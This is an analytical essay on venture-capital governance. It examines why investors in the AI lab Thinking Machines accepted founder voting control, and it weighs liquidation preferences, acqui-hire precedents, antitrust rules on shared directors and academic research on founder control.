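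The pace of the fundraising is a little harder to reconcile with overwhelming demand. Murati was reportedly seeking $2 billion by April 10, and the lab announced the closing on July 15. According to Albania's finance minister, it was still $300 million short in June. It also accepted $10 million from Albania, a fifth of the reported minimum investment. Murati may have made an exception for her native country, and the minister's figures may have been out of date. But the voting terms appeared in documents for potential investors around the start of May. If the minister was right, she was asking for control before she had raised all the money she wanted.

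A fund that disliked Murati's terms could also have backed one of the dozens of new labs that Radical Ventures counted. But few of those labs had a team as well known as hers, and some of their founders may have asked for similar terms.

A more serious difficulty is how much capital such a lab needs. Cloud computing helped founders keep control because it made startups cheaper to build. Training advanced AI models has the opposite effect, since a lab may have to spend billions on computing before it earns anything. The reasoning that Ewens and Malenko tested implies that investors in such a company should get more control than usual, but Murati's investors reportedly got less.

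Competition among investors might resolve this. A lab that needs $2 billion depends on investors as a group, but not on any one of them, provided enough others are willing to fill the round. But few funds can write such large cheques, and fewer still can lead. If Andreessen Horowitz had withdrawn over the voting terms, Murati might have struggled to replace it. There is no public evidence on whether another firm was ready to lead on the same terms, which would probably be the best indication of her leverage.

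Investors can also accept less control in return for a larger share of the company. Ewens and Malenko make this point about startups that have become valuable, where a big enough stake may satisfy investors who have no say over the board. But Murati sold only about a sixth of her company for a record sum. On the reported figures, her investors got neither a large stake nor control, which is what one would expect if her bargaining position was very strong.

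Founders' bargaining power may not last. Malenko observes that investors regain power when capital becomes scarce, and a lab with high computing costs will have to raise more money from them sooner than a software company would. A founder with a weighted board vote could still refuse to give it up, but refusing would be risky if the lab was running out of money.

### Why control and not a higher price

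Even if Murati had all the leverage that Sands described, she could have used it to get something other than control, such as a higher valuation. If the lab had been valued at $12 billion before the investment instead of $10 billion, the same $2 billion would have bought 14.3 percent of the company instead of 16.7 percent, leaving another 2.4 percent for the founders and staff. Founders with enough leverage can push for both price and control, but at some point asking for more of one means accepting less of the other.

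Bargaining power helps explain how much a founder can get, but not which concessions she will choose. Founders may care more about control than about a slightly larger stake. Aggarwal and colleagues cite an argument by the legal scholars Goshen and Hamdani that founders like those of Facebook and Snap highly value the freedom to pursue their own vision. Murati's investors must have minded losing control less than paying more, or they would have offered her a higher price to drop the demand.

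## The view that control cost investors little to give up

If control was worth little to Murati's investors, they had little reason to pay her to drop her demand for it. Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures told Garfinkle in May 2025 how an investor might conclude this. A company such as Microsoft, he reasoned, would pay one or two billion dollars for Murati and her team in an acqui-hire, the purchase of a company mainly to obtain its staff. The liquidation preference would then return the investors' money. With that as their worst case, they were buying "an option in the next Meta, the next Google".

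Butler was describing how others could justify the deal, and his firm is not on Reuters' list of the lab's investors. But Albania's finance minister used part of the same reasoning to explain his government's investment.

### What the preference would pay

No report gives the liquidation preference at Thinking Machines, so these figures are only an illustration. Suppose investors pay $2 billion for one sixth of a company valued at $12 billion. Their preferred stock is non-participating and has a "1x" preference, equal to what they paid. The company has no debts and issues no more shares before someone buys it.

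| Sale price | Investors' payout if they take the preference | Investors' payout if they convert to common stock | What investors choose | Left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.25 billion | $1.5 billion | nothing |
| $3 billion | $2 billion | $0.5 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| $12 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion either way | $10 billion |
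| $50 billion | $2 billion | $8.3 billion | $8.3 billion | $41.7 billion |

Investors convert only if the company sells for more than $12 billion, because a sixth of the price then exceeds $2 billion. For any sale price *S* of at least $2 billion, their payout in billions is 2 + max(0, (*S* − 12)/6). The first term is their money back. The second is what they would earn from an option to buy a sixth of the company at a price that values the whole at $12 billion, so Butler's comparison with an option is apt.

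With $2 billion guaranteed, an investor can be much less optimistic about the lab. Suppose the lab either sells for $50 billion or fails. To double their money on average, investors need a 32 percent chance of success if failure still returns the $2 billion, compared with 48 percent if it returns nothing.

Getting the money back is still a poor result for a venture fund, particularly after several years. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, says the traditional venture model depends on a few very large successes, and warns that hiring deals short of a full acquisition may deprive funds of them. The preference can make a bet on Murati less risky, but investors must also have believed that the lab had a fair chance of becoming enormous.

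### Whether a buyer would pay enough

Butler assumed that a buyer would pay about as much as the lab had raised. Earlier deals gave this assumption some support. In 2024, large technology companies began hiring startups' leaders and licensing their technology without buying the companies. Tech Brew (2025) lists Microsoft's deal with Inflection, Google's with Character.AI and Amazon's with Adept as examples.

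Investors in two of these companies seem to have done acceptably. Verdict, a technology news site, reported that Inflection's backers would receive 1.5 times their investment. According to the venture firm Heavybit, Adept's investors got their money back, though the company had raised more than $400 million without finding much demand for its product.

But most of the prices were too low to repay $2 billion. The licence fees were $650 million for Inflection and $330 million for Adept, according to the newsletter innovest. Google's deal with Character.AI was worth $2.7 billion, according to an article cited in Hutchinson's (2026) law review study of such deals. A lab that has raised $2 billion needs a price near the top of this range to repay its investors, unless it still has much of the cash.

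Two deals in the summer of 2025 made Butler's figure look less ambitious. In June, Meta invested about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI. In July, Google agreed to pay $2.4 billion in a deal with Windsurf, an AI coding company that had raised only about $243 million, according to Heavybit. Both deals became public before Murati's round closed, so her investors could have considered them. But Scale and Windsurf had products and customers, so neither price shows what a buyer would have paid for a team that had neither.

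The form of the deal matters as much as the price, because a liquidation preference applies only to the events the contract names. Clark, in *Investors Undaunted by Spate of AI Acqui-Hires*, describes how the lawyer for Butler's firm, Thomvest, changed the terms of an investment in an AI startup so that "an exclusive and material license" of its intellectual property would count as a liquidation event. Without such wording, a company could license its technology, lose its staff and not owe investors their preference.

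Walker (2025) writes in *Did Windsurf Employees Get Screwed by the Google Deal* that the licence fee in the Windsurf deal reached shareholders as a dividend. Investors can receive much less from a dividend than from a liquidation preference. If the company in the example licensed its technology for $2 billion and paid out the fee equally on every share, the investors would receive $333 million instead of $2 billion. A veto over dividends would help them bargain for more, but it would not let them force a payment.

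Even the lawyer's new wording would apparently miss the Windsurf deal, because it covers only exclusive licences and Google's was non-exclusive. Forgepoint Capital, another venture firm, argues that the old soft landing, in which a large company bought a failed startup and investors recovered their preference, is breaking down because buyers can now take the people and technology they want and bypass the shareholders. The Inflection and Adept payouts show that investors can still recover their money in such deals, but the preference alone does not ensure it.

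### A founder who refuses to sell

Even if the contract covers every kind of deal and a willing buyer exists, the investors collect nothing until the company accepts the offer or winds up. On the terms Palazzolo described, Murati could block an acquisition whatever the other directors wanted. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures objected to the weighted vote for this reason, telling Garfinkle that it effectively removes the other directors from the decision about when to sell. This mattered in practice at Thinking Machines, which Meta reportedly showed interest in buying in 2025.

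The lab spends the money that backs the liquidation preference. When a $2 billion round closes, the lab has enough cash that it could repay the investors in full. If it spends $1 billion a year, it has $500 million left after eighteen months. A sale for $2 billion at that point would still repay the investors in full. If the founder rejects the offer and the lab closes six months later with no cash, the investors have first claim on whatever its equipment and software sell for.

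Founders of struggling labs often have good personal reasons to accept an offer, as Adept's founders did when they got prominent jobs at Amazon. The danger for investors is greatest when a founder still believes in the lab after they have stopped, or when their liquidation preference would leave the founder so little from a sale that continuing looks like the better gamble. Heavybit notes that boards could steer companies such as Adept towards exits that recovered the investment, but a board cannot do that against the founder's wishes if the founder wins every vote.

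Later funding can also weaken the first investors' preference. The Next Web's *Thinking Machines is in talks to raise $6bn, The Information reports* (2026) described talks in September 2026 on a round of $5 billion to $6 billion. If the lab raised $6 billion and all shares, old and new, had a 1x preference and ranked equally, the first investors would hold $2 billion of the $8 billion in preferences. In a $4 billion sale they would get $1 billion, half of what they had paid. If the new shares ranked ahead of theirs, they would get nothing. The usual protective provisions would let them refuse a round on those terms, but refusing might leave the lab without money to continue.

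### Dismissing a founder whose team may leave

Butler's argument is stronger on the power to dismiss the founder. That power is worth most when a business can carry on under someone else. A manufacturer that replaces its chief executive keeps its factories, patents and customers. A pre-product lab consists mainly of researchers, cash and access to computing, and many of the researchers may have joined because of the founder. If investors dismiss the founder and the researchers leave too, the investors lose the team they hoped a large company would buy.

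OpenAI's board discovered in November 2023 how hard such a power can be to use. After it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, nearly all of the staff threatened to leave. He was back within days, and the directors behind the dismissal lost their seats (Chan, 2024, *Microsoft resigns from OpenAI board as antitrust scrutiny intensifies*). Justin Stevens, the founder of the investment firm Overlap Holdings, made a similar point about the Thinking Machines terms, telling Garfinkle that such provisions sometimes only put in writing that the founder is already in charge.

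Forcing a sale is difficult for the same reason. A company that wants to hire Murati and her researchers would pay little for the lab if she opposed the deal and could leave the next day. The buyer in an acqui-hire is paying partly for the founder's consent, whether or not she has a weighted vote. Investors who gave up the power to force such a sale therefore gave up less than it seems.

The most valuable protection that investors appear to have given up is the power to stop the spending, because unspent cash would remain even if every researcher left. With a majority of the board, investors could halt a computing contract before the lab signed it, or cut the budget while they looked for a buyer. With a majority of the shareholder vote as well, they could wind up the company. In the example above, doing so after a year would return about $1 billion, half of their money. On the reported terms,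 Murati could block such a plan at the board, and the founding team's shares could probably block it again in a shareholder vote.

Board control does little to stop individual researchers from leaving. A rival can hire them one at a time and owe the lab's shareholders nothing. After Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, left for Meta, Axios' *Venture capital faces new challenge from AI founders* (2025) suggested a "key-man" provision as one of two remedies. It would give investors a way out if named people left. Venture funds already offer their own backers similar protection.

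The other remedy was to slow vesting, the process by which founders earn the right to keep their shares. According to Axios, many founders now receive 25 percent at the start and 40 percent within a year, so they can leave early with a large holding. An investor worried mainly about losing the team might reasonably care more about these terms than about board votes. Neither Tulloch's vesting terms nor any key-man provision at the lab is public.

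### What later investors can demand

A lab that has spent its first $2 billion has to raise more. If Garfinkle is right that investors restore traditional governance when such a company performs poorly, the first investors gave up control only until the lab ran short of money.

The record at Thinking Machines so far supports only part of this view. By late 2025 the company was seeking a valuation of $50 billion or more, but The Next Web reports that the talks failed, partly because people had left the company. The price under discussion in September 2026 was lower, $40 billion or more before the new investment. Investors could evidently refuse Murati's price. But The Next Web still described her as having voting control over the board, and warned that new investors would have "limited recourse" if her judgement proved poor. None of the reports says that anyone asked her to give up the vote.

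Nvidia, which was in talks to supply about half of the new money, also has little interest in restraining the lab. Thinking Machines had agreed in March 2026 to install at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's systems, so part of any investment would return to Nvidia as sales. If the lab buys too much computing, Nvidia recovers some of its investment loss through those sales, unlike a venture fund.

The first investors' option had gained value on paper by that autumn. They had paid $2 billion for a sixth of the company, a stake worth about $6.7 billion at a $40 billion valuation, before allowing for shares issued since 2025. They can't spend that gain until they sell their shares, and the valuation came from talks that had not produced a signed deal. Still, an investor who reasoned as Butler did would have had no reason for regret at that point.

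### Why an investor may not want a seat

Some investors lose little by leaving the board to the founder because they would rather not sit on it. Meetings and preparation take time, so a partner in a venture firm can serve on only a limited number of boards. According to Axios' *Fed probe of a16z cuts to core of venture capital* (2026), Andreessen Horowitz did not originally plan to take board seats, although it later changed its approach.

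Stakes in rival labs create a harder problem. Andreessen Horowitz, which led the Thinking Machines round, has also backed OpenAI and is a major investor in SpaceX (Sisco and Mascarenhas, 2026, *Andreessen Horowitz focus of DOJ probe over board directors*). Its co-founder Marc Andreessen is a director of Meta. Shareholders may own stakes in competing companies, but directors owe a fiduciary duty to each company they serve. A director of two labs who learns that one is about to hire the other's best researchers cannot be fully loyal to both.

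Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust law from 1914, forbids a person to be a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time. In *The $17 billion DoorDash-Instacart deal puts a spotlight on a16z* (Garfinkle, 2026), Stanford law professor Mark Lemley says that directors with duties to both companies don't want to encourage either to do anything that would hurt the other, so the companies compete less.

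The ban has exceptions for small companies and small overlaps. Both corporations must have capital above a threshold, which the Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, set at $54,402,000 for 2026. The text in the U.S. Code then allows a shared director if any of the following is true of the companies' "competitive sales", meaning one year's revenue from products that compete with the other company's:

- either company's competitive sales are below a second threshold, $5,440,200 for 2026;
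- either company's competitive sales are less than 2 percent of its total sales;
- both companies' competitive sales are less than 4 percent of their respective totals.

Thinking Machines easily exceeded the capital threshold once it had raised $2 billion. But because it had no sales, section 8, as worded, would not have prevented a director of another AI company from joining its board in July 2025. A lab loses this exemption as it begins to sell competing products, although a director who was eligible when elected can stay for a year after becoming ineligible. An investor might therefore have expected to give up a board seat eventually.

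The exemption did not remove all legal risk. The FTC and the Justice Department, which both enforce the Clayton Act, have argued that the broader ban on unfair competition in section 5 of the FTC Act covers gaps in section 8. They also argued that even a board observer may count as a director, according to Bloomberg Government's *Clayton Act Scrutiny’s Rise Calls for Board Interlock Review*. The law firm Proskauer dates this position to January 2025 and notes that Andrew Ferguson, then a Republican FTC commissioner, wrote in support of it. The firm took his support as a sign that enforcement might continue under the new administration.

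Enforcement continued. In September 2025, the FTC announced that three directors of the healthcare company Sevita had resigned in response to its action. In August 2026, Sisco and Mascarenhas reported that the Justice Department was investigating Andreessen Horowitz because one partner sat on the board of the data company Databricks and another sat on the board of its competitor Fivetran. The department had not decided whether to act. The case depends on treating the firm itself as the director of both companies. Only a handful of courts have accepted that reading, so the firm could contest it. Such cases usually end with a director leaving one of the boards.

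The investigation is a poor explanation for the Thinking Machines terms. It was nearly a year old in August 2026, so it probably began after the July 2025 round had closed. Venture firms had largely escaped section 8 before the investigation, partly because many startups were too small and it was often unclear which of them competed. Temkin reported in *DOJ’s Probe into Andreessen Horowitz over Board Seats Baffles VCs* that the news puzzled other investors. Investors who were surprised in 2026 are unlikely to have given up votes in 2025 in anticipation of such a case.

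Research on boards also suggests that conflicts rarely deter investors. Miles, Lemley and Van Loo (2025) used a commercial database of more than 75,000 companies that identifies direct competitors. They found 1,777 cases in which one person sat on the boards of two competitors, and 4,632 in which two people from the same investment firm sat on competitors' boards. About 65 percent of the individuals on competing boards were leaders of private equity firms, venture firms or other funds that invested in those companies. Many firms therefore accept seats despite the conflict, although the counts don't show how many seats investors turned down. Yaron Nili, a law professor at Duke University, told Garfinkle that the overlaps arise because venture firms back several similar startups and often take a seat when they invest heavily.

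### Seats refused and seats never sought

An investor without a board seat may have declined one, or the founder may have refused to offer it. It is often hard to tell which, including in the best-known early example. In May 2009 Digital Sky Technologies (DST), an internet investment group based in London and Moscow, paid $200 million for 1.96 percent of Facebook. Facebook (2009) announced that DST would have neither a board seat nor special observer rights, "consistent with Facebook's practice with other recent investors".

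This wording shows that Facebook had a policy of not giving recent investors board seats, but not whether DST wanted one. DST accepted even less influence than the announcement suggested. Facebook's later IPO filing showed that DST and other shareholders had given Mark Zuckerberg irrevocable proxies to vote their shares. TechCentral, a South African technology news site, reported that these arrangements gave him 56.9 percent of the votes although he owned 28.2 percent of the shares.

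DST's investment in Facebook shows that a sophisticated investor will buy a small stake without control when it admires the company enough. But Facebook already had more than 200 million users, and DST could study how they behaved. The investors in Thinking Machines together bought a much larger stake and had no product to examine.

Microsoft, which had reportedly invested $13 billion in OpenAI, received an observer seat there after Altman's return in 2023. It resigned the seat in July 2024, saying it had seen enough progress to be confident in OpenAI's direction, as Robson reported in *Microsoft gives up OpenAI observer seat amid regulator scrutiny* (2024).

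Regulators in the European Union, Britain and the United States were examining the partnership when Microsoft gave up its observer seat. Alex Haffner, a competition lawyer at the British firm Fladgate, told Chan it was not hard to conclude that this scrutiny had heavily influenced the decision. His explanation is plausible, though Microsoft did not confirm it. OpenAI then ended observer seats and promised regular meetings with partners and investors. Microsoft evidently thought it could protect a very large investment without attending the board, but as a major commercial partner of OpenAI it had influence that an ordinary fund would lack.

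The companies that invested in Thinking Machines alongside the venture firms may also have placed little value on control. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to many competing labs, and a board seat at one could make the others wary. Funds that put in only the reported minimum would have owned too little to expect a seat anyway. The weighted vote took away no power that these investors would otherwise have held.

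Founder voting control reduced the value of any board seat that a larger investor held on behalf of all the investors. Small investors usually rely on the lead investor to watch the company and on independent directors to decide disputes. Neither Section 8 of the Clayton Act nor a shortage of time would stop them from wanting an independent director with no ties to a rival lab. An investor who stays off the board has more reason to want other directors who can outvote the founder, so reluctance to take a seat cannot explain why investors accepted a term that took away that power.

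## The view that founder control makes the company worth more

Investors would have had a good reason to accept Murati's weighted vote if they expected her to build a more valuable company when nobody could overrule her. They owned about a sixth of Thinking Machines, so they stood to receive about a sixth of any increase in its value, whoever made the decisions.

Legal scholars have proposed two explanations of how founder control could make a company worth more. In the first, the founder believes in the company more than the investors do and needs protection from their doubts. In the second, she is more cautious than the investors, who offer her security in return for bolder decisions.

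### Protecting a plan that outsiders cannot judge

A founder who wants to keep control usually has to keep much of her wealth in one company. In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, a 2016 law review article, Goshen and Hamdani ask why anyone would accept this. Economists had usually answered that control brings private benefits, gains that other shareholders do not share, such as excessive pay or favourable deals with the founder's other businesses.

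Goshen and Hamdani argue that a founder who wants none of these benefits may still insist on control because it lets her carry out her plan in her own way. She believes the plan will earn more than an ordinary investment. They call the value she places on it her idiosyncratic vision. The plan need not involve an invention. One of their examples is someone who opens a shoe shop on a street that already has ten because she thinks she can do better. If the founder is right, all shareholders profit in proportion to their shares.

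Conflict arises later, when something goes wrong. Suppose the product is late and the founder asks for more time. She may have had bad luck, she may be a poor manager, or she may already know that the business is doomed and want to keep spending the investors' money. Investors can't tell which from the delay alone. The founder may have only her conviction to offer, or she may have evidence that would lose its value if competitors learned of it. Even when both sides know the same facts, they may disagree about the future. No contract can specify a response to every possible setback, so whoever has control decides whether to continue. If investors have control, they will sometimes close a business that would have succeeded.

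Investors controlled Henry Ford's first firm, the Detroit Automobile Company, and wanted cars on sale at once, while Ford wanted to perfect the design. They shut the company down. Investors also controlled his second firm and eventually replaced him with Henry Leland. At his third, the Ford Motor Company, Ford insisted on control and became very successful. But the investors who had replaced him also did well. Leland renamed their company Cadillac and successfully produced the car Ford had designed. Goshen and Hamdani acknowledge that the story shows how much founders can value control, not that founders are always right.

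A pre-product lab fits this theory well. Outsiders cannot easily judge unfinished research, and a lab has good reason to hide its best results from rivals. Its setbacks are also hard to interpret. When researchers leave, an investor may not know whether the chief executive has failed or a richer company has outbid the lab. Research can also take a long time to produce results. Google's founders made a similar argument for their extra votes, telling shareholders that the first Android phone took more than three years to ship and that the operating system needed another three to reach critical mass.

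Founder control also exposes investors to what economists call agency costs, the losses they suffer when the person running the company manages it badly or diverts its money. Goshen and Hamdani compare three kinds of listed company:

| Ownership | Freedom to pursue a vision | Cost of mismanagement | Cost of diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small shareholders, none in control | Low | Low | Low |
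| Controlling shareholder, one vote per share | High | Low | Medium |
| Dual-class structure | High | High | High |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, based on what a controller gains by taking money out of the company. If she owns 80 percent and takes out a dollar, she gains only 20 cents at other shareholders' expense, compared with 80 cents if she owns 20 percent. Super-voting shares give a founder no more freedom than an ordinary majority stake would, but they let her keep control with a smaller stake, which weakens her incentive to use that freedom well.

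The objection had little force at Thinking Machines in 2025, because the founding team probably still held much of the company. It would gain force if the founders sold most of their shares, and their 100 votes per share would let them do that and keep control. The theory supports control for a founder who has a great deal to lose, but the reported terms don't require her to keep that much at stake.

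Investors often keep another check on founders by paying in stages. Goshen and Hamdani point out that investors who can refuse the next payment still decide whether the business continues, even if the founder makes every management decision. Murati reportedly got control and $2 billion in the same round, so investors could use this check only once she needed more money.

The theory helps explain why a founder might prefer control to a higher price. Her career depends on one company while her investors spread their money over many, so control may be worth more to her than the added risk costs them. But the theory does not show that control raises the value of the average company. An idiosyncratic vision requires only that the founder sincerely believe in her plan, and she may be wrong. *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) describes the opposite danger,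 that a founder will pursue a costly and fanciful vision that increases her personal impact but exposes the company to excessive risk. Investors in a pre-product lab have to guess whether they are backing such a founder.

### Security in return for bold decisions

*Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) starts from the fact that a few investments earn most of a venture fund's returns. In data shared by Chris Dixon, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, about 6 percent of investments produced about 60 percent of returns. The most successful funds also had more losing investments than other funds did. A fund that puts equal amounts into twenty companies still triples its money if nineteen fail and one returns sixty times its cost. Fund managers also like risk because they typically keep 20 percent of the profits and do not share the losses.

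A founder has only one company, so she may sensibly choose a plan that will probably make her comfortably rich over one that will probably fail but might make her a billionaire. Her investors would prefer the riskier plan, because they own shares in many companies and can make up for one failure with gains from the others.

In Broughman and Wansley's account, investors overcome a founder's reluctance to take risks with a largely unwritten bargain. In exchange for her taking the risks, they let her sell some shares early if the company grows, keep her in the job if it struggles, and help her find a respectable way out if it fails. Investors can make the promise to keep her more credible by not asking for the board seats they would need to dismiss her.

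They test the idea with a hypothetical startup that needs $20 million, raised in two rounds of $10 million. After the first round, the founder chooses a cautious or a bold strategy. The early result is then good or bad, with equal probability. The investor provides the second $10 million, the final result is again good or bad with equal probability, and someone buys the company.

| Early result | Final result | Value with cautious strategy | Value with bold strategy |
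|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Bad | $12 million | nothing |
| Bad | Good | $25 million | $50 million |
| Good | Bad | $20 million | nothing |
| Good | Good | $75 million | $150 million |
| *Average* | | *$33 million* | *$50 million* |

The founder can raise the money from two types of investor. A "monitor" takes enough control to replace her at the second round, and does so after a bad early result, which makes the company worth 10 percent more than if she had stayed. A "founder-friendly" investor leaves her in charge. With the bold strategy, monitoring raises the company's average value from $50 million to $51.25 million. The model assumes many investors and few good founders, so investors compete until the founder gets the whole gain through a higher share price. But she values running her own company at $2 million, and with a monitor she has a 50 percent chance of losing that.

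The last assumption is that each extra dollar matters less to her as she gets richer. Broughman and Wansley represent this by measuring her satisfaction as the square root of her wealth, so an uncertain payout is worth much less to her than its average. The table shows what she gets from each deal, in millions of dollars, when investors buy participating preferred stock. The totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.

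| | Monitor | Founder-friendly | Founder-friendly, with early share sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payout | 31.25 | 30.00 | 30.00 |
| Minus the cost to her of bearing risk | 17.54 | 17.25 | 14.79 |
| Plus the value of staying in charge | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| *Total value to the founder* | *14.70* | *14.74* | *17.20* |

The monitor's higher price adds $1.25 million to the founder's average payout. However, she gets that money only if the company succeeds, and the added risk reduces its value to her by $0.29 million, to $0.96 million. The chance of losing her position costs her $1 million. She therefore prefers the founder-friendly investor by about $40,000, even though the company is worth $1.25 million less on average with that investor.

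Broughman and Wansley predict that investors will compete on control as well as price. An investor who pays a higher price leaves the founder with more shares and therefore more risk, so each dollar the investor gives up is worth less than a dollar to the founder. Control is a better offer because it gives her job security, which is worth most when the company is struggling and her shares are worth least. This could explain why Murati's investors gave her control when they might have offered her a higher valuation.

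It is weaker support for the claim that founder control makes a company worth more. In the example, the founder chooses the bold strategy with either type of investor. Both types hold preferred stock and collect their $20 million first, so she gets nothing from a modest sale and has little reason to aim for one. Leaving her in charge therefore doesn't make her bolder, and it gives up the gain from monitoring.

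Fear of dismissal cannot make the founder cautious in this model, because the chance of a bad early result is one half whichever strategy she chooses. At a real lab, though, an ambitious research plan might make a bad early result more likely, and a founder who could lose her job over it might choose safer research. It is then reasonable to argue that job security could raise the company's value by making her more willing to pursue the ambitious plan.

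The last column of the table also suggests that cash may do more than voting control to make a founder bolder. In that column, the investor buys $2 million of her shares at a fair price after a good early result. Her average payout stays the same, but the deal is worth about $2.5 million more to her because she bears less risk. An investor who wants a bolder founder might therefore do better to offer an early share sale and keep the power to dismiss her.

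According to Broughman and Wansley, founder-friendly deals should be most common where outcomes are extreme, monitoring adds little, and the founder is very averse to risk. Outcomes are extreme for a lab that could end up worth nothing or hundreds of billions of dollars. Monitoring may also add little if dismissing the founder would drive away the researchers. Strong risk aversion is more doubtful, because the founder in their model has no wealth of her own, whereas a former chief technology officer of OpenAI could expect well-paid offers if her company failed.

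Andreessen Horowitz, the lead investor in Thinking Machines, also fits the theory. Broughman and Wansley note that the firm has made protecting founders who run their companies central to its strategy. Founders Fund, the venture firm led by Peter Thiel, has a policy of not replacing founders. Broughman and Wansley consider a reputation for protecting founders more important than formal rights, because an investor without board control can still threaten to withhold the next round of funding. A weighted vote would add protection against investors without that reputation, including any who joined later.

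But investors can also encourage risk through their board seats. Parker Conrad, chief executive of the insurance startup Zenefits, recalled telling an Andreessen Horowitz partner on his board that he planned to hire 20 sales representatives by the end of 2014. The partner replied that the target should be five times higher. If founders are too cautious, investors with power over them may be able to push them to take more risk, so a fund that wants risk won't necessarily prefer founder control.

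### How much founder control would have to add

A fund might accept founder control even if it expected to recover less money in most failures, because a small increase in the chance of a huge success can outweigh those losses. Suppose, for illustration, that a huge success would bring investors $30 billion, that the chance of failure is 50%, and that investor control would recover an extra $500 million in a failure, perhaps by stopping the spending sooner. Giving up control then costs investors $250 million on average. Founder control is worth more to them than that if it raises the chance of the huge success by more than $250 million divided by $30 billion, or about 0.83 percentage points.

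The result depends heavily on how much the company would be worth if it succeeded. Investors who kept a one-sixth stake would receive $30 billion if the company were worth $180 billion, but only $8.3 billion if it were worth $50 billion. If investors had control, they might also save more than $500 million by acting early, while half of the lab's $2 billion was still unspent.

| Value of the company in a huge success | Investors' payout | Increase needed if control would recover $500 million | Increase needed if control would recover $1 billion |
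|---|---|---|---|
| $180 billion | $30 billion | 0.83 points | 1.7 points |
| $50 billion | $8.3 billion | 3 points | 6 points |

Because huge successes are rare, an increase of 0.83 percentage points is large in relative terms. If the lab had a 5 percent chance of a huge success under investor control, founder control would have to raise that chance to more than 5.8 percent, an improvement of a sixth. That may be plausible for a founder with exceptional judgement, but it is a large effect to attribute to voting rights.

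By the same arithmetic, founder control could also make the company worth less. If Murati were wrong about the lab's direction and nobody could correct her, the chance of a huge success might fall. A drop of 0.83 percentage points would cost investors another $250 million, on top of what they failed to recover. For a fund that depends on rare successes, the effect of founder control on the best outcomes matters more than the money the fund might recover from a failure.

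### Evidence from startups

Better investors choose better startups and also get board seats more easily, so simply comparing startups with and without investor directors would mislead. In *Venture Capital Contracts*, Ewens, Gorbenko and Korteweg (2019) tried to separate the effect of the contract from the quality of the people who signed it. They studied 1,695 first funding rounds of US startups between 2002 and 2010. They counted a startup as successful if, within seven years, it listed on the stock market or sold for at least twice the capital it had raised, and only 13 percent did.

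Ewens and colleagues modelled the market as a search in which founders and investors meet by chance. The investor offers a contract, and either side can walk away in the hope of meeting someone better. Because chance affects who meets whom, founders of similar ability end up with different investors and different contracts. The researchers used this variation to estimate how each contract term changes a startup's value when the quality of the founder and investor stays the same.

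Investor board seats were associated with slightly more success in an ordinary regression, but in the search model they reduced the value of the average startup. The contract that maximised value gave investors 14.7 percent of the shares and no board seat. It also included a "pay-to-play" clause, which takes some rights away from investors who do not join a later round. A typical contract in the data gave investors 39.6 percent of the shares, a board seat and participating preferred stock. Under those terms, a startup was worth about 83 percent of its value under the best contract.

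Board seats account for only part of that loss, since their effect was about a third as strong as that of participating stock. In some deals, including some with high-quality investors, board seats raised the startup's value. Andreessen Horowitz is so sought after that it would probably count as a high-quality investor. The estimates don't show what causes the loss, but Ewens and colleagues suggest that founders may put in less effort when they have less say over important decisions or when investors monitor them too closely. They cite a survey in which 33 percent of venture capitalists said the board was an important factor in failed investments, slightly more than the share who said it helped successful ones.

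This is good evidence that investor involvement can reduce a startup's value, but it does not show that founders should be able to outvote everyone. An investor with one seat may influence a board without controlling it, and the study did not compare founder-controlled boards with others. Founders and investors can also share control with an independent director. Ewens and Malenko found that such directors were especially common where founders and investors were likely to have larger conflicts, and suggest that these directors may add value by mediating. Under Murati's reported terms, an independent director could advise both sides but not cast a deciding vote.

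Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, instead found that startups tended to have lower valuations when founders kept control. He used data on 6,130 American startups, collected between 2005 and 2012, and compared their valuations just before their latest funding rounds. Having a founder as chief executive was associated with a valuation 17.1 to 22.0 percent lower, and so was having founders in control of the board. If the two effects compound, a company with both would be worth 31 to 39 percent less. The relationship was strongest in startups at least three years old.

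Wasserman argues that founders have to give up control to get the people and money that make a company grow. Lew Cirne founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997 and gave investors three of its five board seats in return for funding. The board later replaced him with an experienced chief executive, who led the company to a $375 million sale. Cirne said he could never have created so much value himself, although he regretted the early decisions that led to his losing the job.

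Murati reportedly raised a record sum from investors without giving up control in return. The theory also applies to co-founders and senior employees, who may want a say in decisions before they commit. If the researchers a lab wants to hire have many other offers, their reluctance to join could hurt the lab more than a shortage of money would.

A startup's success may also explain the link between founder control and low valuations. Successful startups raise more rounds, which tend to shift control to investors, while struggling startups stay small and founder-controlled. Wasserman accounted for permanent differences between companies by tracking those that answered his survey more than once, but growth changes a company's value and its board at the same time. His figures may therefore overstate how much founder control lowers valuations.

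The evidence on the power to dismiss founders is more direct. Broughman and Wansley cite a 2018 study by Ewens and Marx, who reported causal evidence that venture investors improve a startup's performance by replacing its founder. Replacement made a stock market listing or an attractive acquisition more likely. Yet investors seem to replace founders less often than they used to. In a study from the mid-1990s, 40 percent of founding chief executives had lost the job within forty months. Among startups that first raised venture capital between 2004 and 2014, about 15 percent had replaced the founder with an outsider within four years.

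Some companies benefit from replacing their founders, but that does not show what would happen if investors replaced a founder like Murati, whose staff might follow her out. At the first round, though, investors cannot know which founders will be indispensable. *For Startups Giving Up Control Is Key to Creating Value*, a strategy+business summary of Wasserman's research, adds that losing a charismatic or creative founder can itself make investors hesitate.

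### Evidence from listed companies

Researchers can track founder control for longer in listed companies. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste matched American dual-class companies with similar companies with one class of shares. The dual-class companies had higher valuations around the time they listed, but the advantage faded as they aged. In *Sticking Around Too Long?*, Kim and Michaely also found that young dual-class companies traded at a premium, but that older ones fell behind comparable companies in valuation, profit margins, innovation and labour productivity.

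This pattern fits the idea that control is most useful while outsiders cannot yet judge the founder's plan. But selection could also explain the early premium. Investors let the founders they most admire go public with extra votes, so a high valuation may be the reason a founder gets control rather than a result of it. Selection explains the later decline less easily, and that decline is a reason to be wary of control that never expires.

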